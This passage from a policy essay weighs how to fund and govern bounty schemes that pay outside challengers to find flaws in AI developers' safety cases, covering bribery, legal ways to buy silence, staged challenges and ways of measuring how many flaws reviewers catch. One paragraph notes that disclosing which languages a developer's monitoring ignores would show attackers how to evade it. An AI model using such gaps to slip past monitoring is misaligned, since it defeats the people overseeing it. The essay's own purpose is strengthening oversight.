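Philanthropic donors can pay for challenges that no developer would commission and no legislature has yet funded. They already fund a large part of AI safety research. They can also act quickly and accept that most searches for flaws will find nothing.

But a donor's independence needs checking too. Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder behind Coefficient Giving, and Jaan Tallinn, another large donor to AI safety work, were both early investors in Anthropic, so a challenger with a grant from either should disclose it when reviewing Anthropic or its rivals. The investments don't show that either donor has influenced anyone's findings, and both men have funded plenty of criticism of AI companies. The field also has few big donors, so a critic who offends one may have only two or three others to ask. This is a milder version of depending on developer A.

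Government grants come from taxpayers, and a developer has no direct say in them. Britain's AI Safety Institute announced up to £8.5 million in 2024 for research on how to protect society from AI risks. Such programmes usually fund projects that researchers describe in advance, so a grant committee can't do much when a developer publishes a safety case only days before releasing a model. Governments could instead pay a few groups a retainer to examine new safety cases as they are published. Ministers who want to attract AI companies may be reluctant to do this, and more reluctant to renew a retainer after a group has embarrassed one of those companies.

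### Fines and falling share prices

A bounty can also come out of the wrongdoer's penalty. Under the False Claims Act, an American who exposes fraud against the government can receive between 15% and 30% of what the government recovers. In large cases, the SEC pays people whose information led to penalties 10% to 30% of those penalties. New York City gives residents who report idling lorries a quarter of the fine.

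These rewards seem to work. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the government is a big customer and the False Claims Act often applies, compared with 14% in industries where such rewards were not available. The industries differ in other ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap.

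Illinois's law allows fines of up to $1 million for a violation and $3 million for repeated ones, according to FMG Law. If the state gave challengers a quarter of any fine, a challenger could earn up to $250,000 for a single violation, the same as the Grade A reward in the schedule used earlier. Nobody would have to raise the money beforehand, and the developer could not withhold it.

Most flaws in safety cases break no law. The engrossed bill forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith. An honest developer with a hopeless test would owe nothing, and the challenger would be paid nothing. Only the attorney general can bring a case, which might take years. A challenger with a 10% chance of ending up with $250,000 can expect $25,000 on average, against $96,000 for a full review.

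Fines are much better suited to cases where there is evidence that a developer was dishonest, such as by running a test twice and reporting only the pass. Insiders are more likely to have that evidence than outside challengers. If the state wants fines to support ordinary challenges, it could pay them into the common pool, which would then offer fixed bounties. The pool should not rely on fines, since that income would dwindle as developers became more careful.

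Short sellers don't need anyone's permission to get paid. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, publishes bad news about the company, then buys the shares back at a lower price, returns them and keeps the difference. In September 2020 Hindenburg Research, which had bet against the electric lorry company Nikola, reported that a promotional video of a moving lorry showed it rolling down a hill. Nikola later conceded that the lorry was not moving under its own power.

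The closest precedent for AI safety claims involves pacemakers. In 2016 MedSec, a small security company, found flaws in heart devices made by St. Jude Medical. It took its findings to the investment firm Muddy Waters, which bet against St. Jude's shares and published a report. MedSec's pay depended partly on the profits from that bet. The shares fell about 5% that day. St. Jude sued, and researchers at the University of Michigan disputed one of the demonstrations. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration confirmed that the devices had vulnerabilities, and about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States needed a software update.

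The challengers were broadly right, and they got paid without the company's consent. But they told the public before the company had a chance to repair anything, so people with the devices in their chests learned of flaws that had not been fixed. A bounty programme would have required MedSec to wait, which a short seller can't do because the profit comes from surprising the market.

To recover $96,000 from a 5% fall, a challenger would have to short nearly $2 million of shares, and would lose as much if the price rose by 5% instead. In practice they would need to partner with a short seller like Muddy Waters. The developer's shares also have to be publicly traded, and their price has to react to the challenge. Alphabet, Google's parent company, makes most of its money from advertising, so its share price might not move if somebody refuted the safety case for a Gemini model.

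Investors respond to what a flaw will cost the company. If a model exposes the public to a small risk of catastrophe and the company to a slightly delayed launch, the share price will reflect the delay and not the public risk. Short selling therefore has the same problem as before, that a developer bears only part of the harm from a false safety claim. It rewards challengers for finding flaws that are expensive for shareholders, and it gives them a reason to make a Grade C flaw sound like a Grade A one for long enough to profit from a fall in the share price. Anyone who publishes a criticism while holding a short position should disclose it, and an adjudicator can then judge the evidence as usual.

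## Collusion, bought silence and challenge staged for show

A challenger can make money by reporting a flaw, much as a short seller does by publishing bad news about a company. But the developer may pay the challenger more to keep the flaw private than the organiser will pay for reporting it.

If publishing a flaw would cost the developer more than the bounty an outside body offers, any bribe between the two amounts leaves both the developer and the challenger better off, at the public's expense. Suppose a Grade A flaw earns a $250,000 bounty, and publishing it would cost the developer $5 million in delays and lost sales. A $1 million bribe would give the challenger four times the bounty and save the developer $4 million.

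### What silence costs

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) studied organisations where a supervisor reports on a worker to an owner. He argued that deals of this kind can considerably reduce how hard supervisors look for problems and how much they report. The standard remedy is to pay the supervisor at least as much for a damaging report as the worker would pay to suppress it. Here, that means raising the bounty to $5 million.

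This would be expensive, because the organiser can't tell which challengers would take a bribe. Kofman and Lawarree (1996), in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, point out that deterring collusion means rewarding honest auditors as well as dishonest ones for refusing bribes. If a scheme paid for ten Grade A flaws a year and only one of the ten finders was corruptible, the higher reward would cost an extra $47.5 million a year to prevent one bribe. In the opening example, exposing a serious flaw was worth $5 million to the public, so the organiser would do better to tolerate the bribe.

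Having more finders is a cheaper protection. If *n* people find the flaw independently, the developer has to pay each of them at least *B*, since any one of them could collect the full bounty if the others kept quiet. Silence therefore costs at least *nB*, and it is no longer worth buying when

*nB* > *H*.

With these numbers, the cost of buying silence is enough to prevent it only if more than 20 people find the flaw. Few safety cases will attract 20 competent readers, let alone 20 who all find the same flaw.

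People who take money to keep quiet sometimes talk anyway. Suppose each bribed finder has a 10% chance of doing so. The chance that nine finders all stay silent is then 0.9 to the ninth power, or about 39%. That makes their silence worth about $1.9 million to the developer, but it costs $2.25 million, so nine finders are enough to make bribery unprofitable. The organiser could make silence even less reliable by letting challengers who took a bribe report it later and still collect the bounty. This would reward some dishonest people, but it would also make bribing them less worthwhile for the developer.

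Heavier penalties can backfire. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) models shareholders who use an auditor to check on a manager. In this model, raising the manager's punishment raises the bribe he may offer. Similarly, a $5 million fine for publishing an unsound safety case would raise *H* to $10 million, and more than 40 finders would then be needed to prevent bought silence. A fine for hiding a flaw is better, because the developer can avoid it by letting the challenger report.

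Such a fine works only if somebody might discover the deal. Kofman and Lawarree compare internal auditors, who are free but may collude, with external auditors, who are expensive but honest, and show that the best contract may bring in external auditors at random. Suppose the organiser sends an incorruptible second reviewer to one case in five, and this reviewer catches 60% of serious flaws. A hidden flaw then has a 12% chance of being found, and the fine for hiding it has to exceed about $35 million to make the bribe unprofitable. If the second reviewer examined every case, a fine of about $2.9 million would be enough, but at $200,000 a review, the second reviews would double the cost of reviewing.

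A developer can also pay people not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes this from paying a supervisor to misreport, and finds that the employer can ignore payments not to look if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. Reviews of safety cases are not cheap, so an organiser should worry about such payments. In the earlier example, a challenger could expect to make only $6,500 from a quick first reading, so an offer of slightly more would persuade them not to start. The developer could deter 20 challengers for about $130,000 by offering each a little consulting work on something else.

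The organiser could detect many of these deals by comparing its register of challengers with a list of everyone the developer pays. If somebody signs up to examine a safety case, reports nothing and becomes the developer's consultant a month later, the organiser should ask what happened. Publishing the list would be easy for the developer, but some experts with several clients would rather stay away than be named.

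### Legal ways to buy silence

Most developers will never need to offer a bribe, because a bounty can legally buy the same silence. The two biology bounties described earlier, for example, restrict what participants may disclose. If nobody else pays for such findings, *B* is only what the challenger would gain by publishing, perhaps a conference talk and a few citations. Anthropic's $35,000 bounty could easily be worth more than that.

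Thirty years ago, some software researchers published bugs immediately because companies ignored private reports, while companies complained that publication helped attackers. In *Everything Old Is New Again*, Albert, a technology lawyer, describes the compromise they reached, in which researchers keep quiet for a limited time while the company tries to fix the bug. Albert argues that some bounty contracts break this compromise by forbidding researchers from ever sharing their findings, and wants platforms to ban such terms. Schneier (2025), in *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure*, adds that giving companies time is a good idea only while researchers can still threaten full disclosure.

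ProPrivacy's *Dark Side of Bug Bountys* reports that Zoom offered Jonathan Leitschuh a bounty for a flaw he had found in its software, but he turned it down because he would have had to keep quiet even after the flaw was fixed. Schneier's *Bug Bounty Programs Are Being Used to Buy Silence* quotes Leitschuh's complaint that bounty platforms don't hold companies to a 90-day deadline. Some agreements also forbid researchers to mention that a private bounty exists, so outsiders can't tell how often a company has paid for silence.

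Bug bounty platforms' rules give companies plenty of ways to keep reports private. binreaper's *The Disclosure Gap* (2026), a personal blog post comparing four platforms, rates HackerOne's terms as the friendliest to researchers. By default, HackerOne can publish a report 30 days after the company resolves it, but companies can opt out in several ways. Dark Reading's *Pulling Back the Curtain on Bug Bounties* warns that a company may decide not to fix a privately reported bug, and that there is a good chance somebody else has found it too.

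Non-disclosure also stops challengers from comparing their findings. If a developer tells four of them that their findings duplicate earlier reports, none of them can check whether that is true.

Job offers can buy silence without mentioning the flaw. Suppose a challenger privately reports a Grade A flaw, and the developer offers them a job paying $150,000 a year more than their current one. Two years in that job are worth more than the bounty, and the challenger is unlikely to publicise a flaw that would embarrass their new employer. The offer may be sincere, and Rethink Priorities counts the discovery of talented people among the benefits of safety bounties, so banning these offers would discourage some good challengers. It seems better to have challengers file their findings with the organiser before they discuss work with the developer. This would also help with repeat consulting contracts.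 But the developer would lose the chance to repair a flaw before any outsider heard about it.

The best-documented misuse of a bug bounty took place at Uber, the ride-hailing company. According to the Ninth Circuit's amended opinion, in the *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025), hackers broke into Uber's data in October 2016 and downloaded the names and driver's license numbers of about 600,000 people. Uber's security chief, Joseph Sullivan, and his colleagues tracked down the hackers, and Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty. In return, the hackers agreed to delete the data and signed a non-disclosure agreement that falsely described the break-in as research. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating Uber over a similar breach in 2014, but nobody at Uber told the agency about the new one.

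At the appeal hearing, a prosecutor said that Sullivan had to raise the bounty's $10,000 maximum to make the payment. One judge asked at what point a bounty becomes "unauthorized hush money", as Courthouse News reported. The court upheld Sullivan's convictions for obstructing the investigation and concealing a felony, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear his case, according to MLex's *Former Uber security officer denied US high court review of conviction* (2026).

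The silence lasted more than a year, until Uber's new chief executive discovered the truth, fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach. An outside auditor with the bounty's payment records could have noticed much sooner that one award was ten times the usual maximum. A developer could easily give an auditor those records and every non-disclosure agreement, although challengers who use pseudonyms might object.

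The court held that Uber could not make the hackers' access lawful by permitting it afterwards. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Court Ruling on Bug Bounties Just Made the Internet Less Safe* argues that the ruling exposes researchers acting in good faith to prosecution. An organiser can reduce this risk by getting the developer's written permission before testing starts.

### Flaws that are dangerous to publish

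Developers have good reason to hide a working method of extracting weapons instructions, and a 90-day deadline may expire before they have blocked it. They have much less reason to hide most flaws in an argument. An attacker learns nothing useful from hearing that the test tasks don't resemble real work. But attackers would learn which languages to use from a report that the developer's monitoring ignores certain ones.

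Secrecy also deprives the public of warnings. Rethink Priorities worries that people who would have posted a dangerous example online will submit it to a private bounty instead. It cites one adviser's view that public testing of Sydney, an erratic Microsoft chatbot, did very little harm and led policymakers to consult AI safety researchers. It therefore recommends that judges publish submissions by default and explain publicly why they withhold any others. It acknowledges, however, that allowing some submissions to be withheld gives developers an excuse to withhold harmless ones.

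Delaying publication can make bribery less attractive as well as protect the public. If the developer has 90 days to repair the flaw first, publication might cost it $1 million instead of $5 million. Buying silence would then become too expensive with five finders instead of 21.

The organiser could publish the grade and the affected claim immediately, and the details after 90 days. If the developer wants longer, the adjudicator should decide, and should publish how many extensions each developer has received. No contract should stop a challenger from telling the adjudicator about a flaw. A similar SEC rule forbids companies to use confidentiality agreements to keep people from reporting violations to it. Publishing still carries some risk, because attackers can learn from even a bare notice that somebody has beaten a safeguard, and the adjudicator may misjudge when the details are safe to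 release.

### Planted flaws, leaked flaws and whistleblowers

An employee could also create a flaw for a friend to find. Someone who helps write a safety case might leave out a necessary control test, tell an outsider where to look and take half of the $250,000. This would be hard to prove, because a deliberate omission looks the same as a careless one.

Leaking an existing flaw is easier. In 2022 HackerOne dismissed an employee who had read other people's bug reports and submitted the same bugs to customers for money. A customer had complained about a suspicious report, and HackerOne's logs showed that only one employee had opened all the reports in question.

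The organiser of a safety bounty would need similar records of who wrote each part of the safety case, who had access to the drafts and what ties each challenger has to the developer's staff. It should look closely at a challenger who keeps finding flaws in one employee's work, or who cites details the developer never released. It could also hold back half of any large award for six months while it checks. Honest challengers would have to wait for their money, and employees who know somebody is reading the logs may stop writing down their doubts.

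A leak can help the public, for example when an employee reveals that managers have buried a serious flaw, and an organiser should want to hear about it. The False Claims Act and the SEC's reward programme openly pay insiders for such information. The figures below cover the year to September 2025 and come mainly from the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* and the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The amount awarded under the False Claims Act is from Mondaq's *Department of Justice Announces Record-Breaking Year for False Claim Act Cases*.

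| | False Claims Act | SEC programme |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower's share | Typically 15% to 30% of the recovery | 10% to 30% of the penalties collected |
| New reports | 1,297 lawsuits | About 27,000 tips |
| Awards to whistleblowers | Over $330 million | Over $60 million, to 48 people |
| Who pursues the case | The whistleblower or the government | The SEC |

Both programmes have rules that would discourage planting. The SEC reduced four awards that year because the whistleblowers had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. Under the False Claims Act, a court can cut the share of anyone who planned and initiated the fraud, and anyone convicted for their role gets nothing. A safety bounty should go further and pay nothing to anyone who knowingly created the flaw, since even a reduced award could make planting worthwhile.

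Whistleblowers' lawsuits accounted for more than $5.3 billion of the $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments under the False Claims Act. *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025*, by TAF Coalition, a group that champions such lawsuits, reports that $2.29 billion came from cases the government had declined to take over. So cases that officials pass up can still be valuable. But the total is weak evidence of the quality of a typical lawsuit, because it includes judgments that defendants may be appealing and one very large judgment can account for much of a year's total.

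The whistleblowers' $330 million is about 6% of the $5.3 billion, though some whistleblowers may not have received their share yet. Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Announces Highest-Ever Annual False Claims Act Recoveries* (2026) calls the awards remarkably low. The SEC's awards are even less predictable, falling from $600 million in fiscal 2023 to $255 million in 2024 and $60 million in 2025, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*.

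Reporting to the SEC costs almost nothing, and two people sent about 12,000 of the 27,000 tips, after sending more than 14,000 the year before. The SEC can permanently bar anyone who makes three frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five people in 2025. Limiting how many undecided submissions each person can have would reduce this volume more directly, but it could delay a genuine tip.

Paying whistleblowers a percentage of the penalty has a clear advantage over a fixed bounty because the reward rises along with the bribe a developer could offer. If the penalty is the developer's only loss and a whistleblower gets 30% of it, matching that reward for four independent finders would cost more than the penalty, whether it is $1 million or $1 billion. At 10%, it would take eleven finders. But a developer usually has more to lose than the penalty, and most flaws in safety cases lead to no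 penalty at all.

### Challenge staged for show

Some companies invite criticism mainly so that they can say they did. Palant (2018), in *If your bug bounty program is private, why do you have it*, describes private bounty programs on HackerOne with no activity. He suggests that these programs offer no reward, expect people to buy unusual hardware, or have impossible descriptions. He also thinks some companies keep their programs private because they intend to fix only a few of the worst bugs each year, which would look terrible in public.

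A developer could easily stage a challenge to the claim that its model cannot complete multi-day tasks unaided. It could invite ten friendly researchers, give them only 48 hours with the model and announce that none of them had got it to finish a multi-day task.

A sincere scheme may also attract few people and find nothing, so outsiders need more than the number of findings to tell it from one staged for show.

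| Sign of staging | Record that would reveal it | Countermeasure | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scope is too narrow to test the claim | The challenge's rules, next to the published claim | The adjudicator sets the scope | Outsiders need more access, which takes more security work |
| The challengers are mild | Everyone invited, with their past findings and ties to the developer | Somebody else fills half the places | Some of those people will waste the developer's time |
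| Nobody gets the prize | Every submission, ruling and payment date | A third party holds the prize money from the start | The money sits idle |
| The findings change nothing | The safety case before and after each ruling | The developer answers in writing before the launch decision | Launches take longer |

Holding the prize money in advance helps only when an organiser admits that it owes a prize but fails to pay. It would not have got Robert Zeidman his $5 million from Mike Lindell, because the arbitrators and the appeals court disagreed about whether he had won.

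A safety case that never changes may be sound, but if the adjudicator has upheld six material flaws and the developer has only tidied the wording, the challenge has had no real effect. A developer could also leave in a few harmless mistakes so that it can announce that it fixed them. Readers should therefore look at the grades of the flaws and ignore the number of fixes.

### Assigned critics and sincere ones

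A developer may choose mild challengers without meaning to, for example by asking one of its own engineers to argue against the safety case. Psychologists have tested whether such a devil's advocate has the same effect as someone who really disagrees.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case and read arguments that appeared to come from other people but that the researchers had written in advance. Two of these people agreed with the participant that the amount should be low. In some groups, another wanted a high amount, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked them to play devil's advocate. The arguments were identical, but participants who read them as a devil's advocate's mainly thought of more reasons for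 their original view. The sincere dissenter did more to make participants consider other possibilities.

In a second experiment, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, measured the number and quality of people's solutions. Some devil's advocates were known to agree with the position they had to argue, others were known to disagree with it, and the rest kept their opinions to themselves. The sincere dissenter was more effective than any of them. Apparently, people discount an argument they know was assigned, even if the speaker believes it. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending, and that a sincere dissenter can free other people to disagree even when the dissenter is wrong.

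Devil's advocates do better in other experiments, mostly because those experiments compare them with something else. In *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (1986), David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan found that groups using a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, although the consensus groups were happier with their decisions. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than groups that debated two opposing positions, but took longer to make a plan.

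An assigned critic therefore seems better than no critic but worse than a sincere one. The exercises were short and the participants had little at stake, so a safety team might respond differently to criticism a week before a launch.

A paid challenger falls somewhere between a sincere dissenter and a devil's advocate. They may believe their objection, but the developer's staff can still dismiss it as something they were paid to say. Letting challengers choose which steps to attack should help, because they will usually choose the ones they doubt. Before hiring anyone, the organiser could also ask candidates to write down how likely the claim is to be true and which step they trust least. If all ten challengers started out 95% sure that the developer was right, the organiser has probably hired ten devil's advocates. Candidates may exaggerate their doubts to get the work, though, and a committed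 sceptic may be as reluctant to admit a mistake as the developer.

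## Testing whether the scheme finds real flaws

A scheme can have independent funding, a fair judge and sincere challengers, and still miss most of the flaws in a safety case. The easiest results to publish are the number of flaws found and the money paid out, but neither measures how many flaws remain. If a year of searching finds nothing, the safety case may be sound, the challengers may be weak, or the pay may have been too low for skilled people to search thoroughly. A long list of findings is just as hard to interpret, because it could come from a bad safety case or a lenient judge.

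Suppose one in six safety cases contains a Grade A flaw, as in the earlier example. If challengers catch 60% of such flaws, a search that finds nothing lowers the chance that the case contains one from 17% to about 7%. If they catch only 10%, the chance falls to about 15%, so the search provides almost no evidence. The organiser therefore needs to know the detection rate, and can't work it out from its accounts.

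### Planting flaws

An independent body can measure challengers' detection rate by inserting known flaws into a copy of the safety case. If challengers find seven of ten inserted flaws, the rate is about 70% for flaws of that kind.

For the multi-day claim, the body might plant flaws by changing a time limit in one table so that it contradicts the text, extending the conclusion from the tested software tasks to all work lasting several days, or deleting the caveat that the model had no memory between sessions. Challengers should get the altered copy before the developer publishes the original, so that they can't find the planted flaws by comparing the two. The body must remove these flaws before anyone uses the document to make a decision. The contract should warn challengers that planted flaws earn no bounty, which is fair only if they are also paid a fee.

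Ten flaws are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. If challengers find seven, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 35% to 93%. With 50 flaws spread over several safety cases, finding 35 would narrow the interval to between 55% and 82%.

Medical journals have tested their own reviewers by planting flaws in papers. In 1998, Godlee et al. put eight weaknesses into a paper that a journal had already accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who sent back reports commented on an average of two of the eight. None spotted more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*. Neither hiding the authors' names from some reviewers nor requiring some to sign their reports significantly changed how many weaknesses they found.

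Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, tested 607 reviewers from the BMJ, a British medical journal, with three papers that each had nine major errors planted in them. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33% of those planted. Training had only a slight effect. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, likewise concludes that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

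The error reviewers caught most often was biased randomisation, a fault in how researchers assign patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had noticed it, compared with less than 40% of those who did not reject. Some reviewers may therefore have given favourable reviews only because they missed the error.

These reviewers spent an average of less than two hours on a paper, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*. A paid team with 640 hours should do much better, but we can't estimate how much better from the journal experiments.

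### What AI reviewers catch

Several researchers ran the same kind of test on AI reviewers in 2026. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best of 11 systems and settings caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions. For example, Litvak deleted one paper's statement that it reported every measure and exclusion, and no system pointed out that the researchers might have left some out.

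Litvak's first set of errors was so basic that the models caught nearly all of them, and he had to start again with subtler ones. An organiser that used errors that were too easy could wrongly conclude that its challengers were excellent. Litvak's figures are approximate because he did not check all 100 errors by hand and used a language model to decide which ones the systems had caught.

He did not measure false alarms either. One version of GPT-5.5 caught 66 planted errors but made 704 comments, and nobody knows how many of the others were right. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors, ranging from subtle to blatant, in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers. They also gave each system a clean copy of every paper to check for false alarms. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the comments on clean copies were clearly wrong.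 But among objections to the mathematics, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

The share of errors caught depended heavily on how Zubeldia and colleagues set up the reviewer. Claude Code, an AI agent made by Anthropic, caught 29% of the astrophysics errors when told in one sentence to write a referee's report, and 61% with detailed instructions. Their own system, Skepthical, which had to open the cited papers, caught 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 27%. For a safety case, the equivalent would be requiring challengers to open the test logs instead of trusting the developer's summary.

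In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields, including faulty reasoning and bad experimental design. The best review system caught 71.6% of the errors, and pooling six models raised this to 83.3%. When they offered one system to the public, users liked more comments than they disliked, and complained mainly about false alarms and nitpicking.

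The papers and errors were different from those given to the medical reviewers, so comparing these rates with the reviewers' 25% to 33% doesn't show that AI is twice as good. Zubeldia and colleagues also left out missing controls, inadequate experiments and questions of interpretation because these are hard to score, though they make up much of what the DeepMind reviewers complained about. An organiser that plants only wrong numbers won't learn how well its challengers find these other flaws.

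### Estimating how many flaws remain

Planted flaws include only those somebody has thought of. To estimate how many real flaws remain undiscovered, the organiser can have two teams examine the same case without talking to each other.

Suppose team X finds 12 flaws and team Y finds 10, with six in common. Team Y found six of team X's 12, so it seems to catch about half of what is there. If its ten flaws are half of the total, the total is

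12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

The teams have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different flaws between them, so about four remain.

Biologists count animals this way, marking the ones they catch and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, explain how software engineers borrowed the method, and prefer a version by the statistician Chapman that corrects for small numbers. It adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result, which gives 19.4 here.

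The estimate depends heavily on how the adjudicator counts duplicates. If the adjudicator matched only four flaws across the two teams' lists, the estimated total would be 30, with 12 still to find. If eight matched, it would be 15, with one left. The organiser should therefore settle the rule for duplicates, such as the same-repair test, before seeing either list.

Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. Suppose the case contains 30 flaws and neither team can see ten of them. The teams could still find 12 and 10 of the other 20, with six in common, and the estimate would still be 20. That would imply four flaws were left, when there would actually be 14. If both teams relied on the AI systems that Litvak tested, the estimate would miss his seven omissions for the same reason.

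Obvious flaws also make the estimate too low, because both teams tend to find them. Zubeldia and colleagues measured this overlap between pairs of AI reviewers on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means identical findings. The pairs scored between 0.2 and 0.54. But Skepthical and the well-instructed Claude Code scored only about 0.04 on both citation and numerical errors, apparently because they work differently. This is another reason for the organiser to choose challengers who think differently from one another.

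The organiser should give both teams the same parts of the case. If statisticians read only the test results and security engineers read only the section on monitoring, their lists will hardly overlap and the formula will greatly overestimate the number of flaws. If the organiser does divide the case, the estimate covers only the parts that both teams have read.

The record in software inspection is mixed. Inspectors read code or design documents to look for defects, and on average they find 57% of them, according to a review that El-Emam and Laitenberger cite. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated two-person inspections under 48 sets of conditions and tested whether the estimate led to the right decision about inspecting again. Chapman's version of the estimate did better than the usual practice of never inspecting again, but that is a fairly weak baseline, and no real inspectors took part.

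Studies of the estimates' accuracy are less encouraging. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of capture-recapture was accurate enough and the estimates were substantially too low. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also report underestimates, which they tried to correct with a factor based on experience. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* warns of extreme overestimates and underestimates.

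These results are compatible, because an organiser can be right to search again without knowing exactly how many flaws are left. The organiser should treat the estimate as a rough minimum. If the estimate is four remaining flaws, there is good reason to keep looking, but the organiser shouldn't stop just because the estimate is zero.

The planted flaws provide a second estimate of the total number of real flaws. If the two teams together caught seven of ten planted flaws, the 16 real ones they found would be about 70% of the total, which suggests there are about 23. This estimate is also too low if the planted flaws were easier to spot than the real ones. Neither method shows whether the missing flaws are Grade C or Grade A, and one safety case contains too few Grade A flaws to estimate their number separately.

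### What should change as a result

Finding flaws is useful only if somebody acts on them. Five measures would help an organiser tell whether anyone does, although each could mislead.

| Measure | How to record it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Claims narrowed | Compare the wording before and after each ruling | A developer can start with an absurdly broad claim |
| Decisions changed | Have the developer file its plans before the review | It can file plans it never meant to carry out |
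| Time to answer | Count the days to a ruling and to a repair | Hasty rejections improve the figure |
| Share of effort spent on triage | Divide the hours of first sorting by all paid hours | The share also falls if the sorting is careless |
| Later incidents that no challenger foresaw | Search every past submission after an incident | Serious incidents are rare, and some stay secret |

The most important test is whether the review changes the developer's decisions. To check this, the developer needs to file its plan before the review, though the plan can stay sealed until the review is over. Otherwise, the developer could say that it had always intended to delay the launch, or that the review had persuaded it to add a safeguard it was already building.

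Any measure of how long challengers wait for a ruling has to include submissions that are still waiting. If 20 challengers got a ruling within a week and 30 have heard nothing for six months, averaging only the 20 would make the scheme look fast.

After an incident, the organiser should search the rejected submissions as well as the accepted ones. If a challenger described the failure and the panel rejected the submission, the scheme needs better judges. If the panel accepted the objection and the developer ignored it, better judges won't help. If nobody submitted anything like it, the scheme needs different challengers. To count as foresight, a submission should describe how the failure would happen, because a vague warning such as "monitoring may fail" will fit almost any incident.

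Satisfaction surveys are a poor test of whether challengers find real flaws. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a system that reviewed 22,977 conference papers in less than a day. In a survey, authors and committee members preferred its reviews to human ones on technical accuracy and other measures. But people can be pleased with a review that misses a serious error, and a developer in a hurry might be most pleased with challengers who found nothing.

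### One year's budget

Suppose an independent body uses levy money to run a scheme for one safety case for a year. A lottery picks two qualified teams of four, and each spends a month on the case (640 hours in total) before the developer publishes it. The teams work separately on a copy with planted flaws. The developer then publishes the clean version, and anyone can claim the usual bounties of $250,000 for a Grade A flaw and $25,000 for a Grade B. If both teams find the same flaw, they share the bounty. A three-member panel rules on any submission that the developer does not accept.

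Each team earns $120,000 for a completed review. This is well above the earlier reading fee of $46,000 because the case may be sound, so a team can't count on bounties. If the checks catch three out of four teams that stop after a week, $120,000 is just enough to make finishing as profitable as stopping.

About 40 ordinary submissions arrive each year. A first reading takes 20 minutes and costs $50. Half go on to a full ruling, which costs $300. A Grade A flaw takes the panel another 120 hours, at $150 an hour.

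In one version of the year, the organiser waives deposits, so 500 weak submissions also arrive. The first reader screens out 90% of them, leaving 50. The panel wrongly accepts 2% of those as Grade B, resulting in one mistaken award.

| | No flaw | One Grade A flaw | 500 weak submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two paid teams | $240,000 | $240,000 | $240,000 |
| Computing and model access | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
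| Panel's study of the case | $36,000 | $36,000 | $36,000 |
| Planted-flaw test | $24,000 | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| Administration | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| First readings | $2,000 | $2,000 | $27,000 |
| Full rulings | $6,000 | $24,000 | $21,000 |
| Bounties | $0 | $250,000 | $25,000 |
| **Total** | **$408,000** | **$676,000** | **$473,000** |

Most of the money pays for the search, whether or not anyone finds a flaw. The organiser also needs a reserve for bounties. With $400,000, it could pay bounties for one Grade A flaw and six Grade B flaws.

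The weak submissions add only $65,000 because the first reader stops most of them before they reach the panel. If all 500 went to the panel, the rulings would cost $150,000, and a 2% error rate would lead to ten mistaken awards costing another $250,000. The total cost for the year would be $808,000, more than in the year with a real Grade A flaw. An organiser could reasonably start without deposits and introduce them if the queue grows.

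A first reader who is too strict is harder to notice. If they reject the only Grade A flaw, the organiser spends about $408,000 and the year's results look the same as if there had been nothing to find. Having a second person reread 50 rejected submissions would cost $2,500 at the same rate and give some idea of how often the first reader rejects real flaws.

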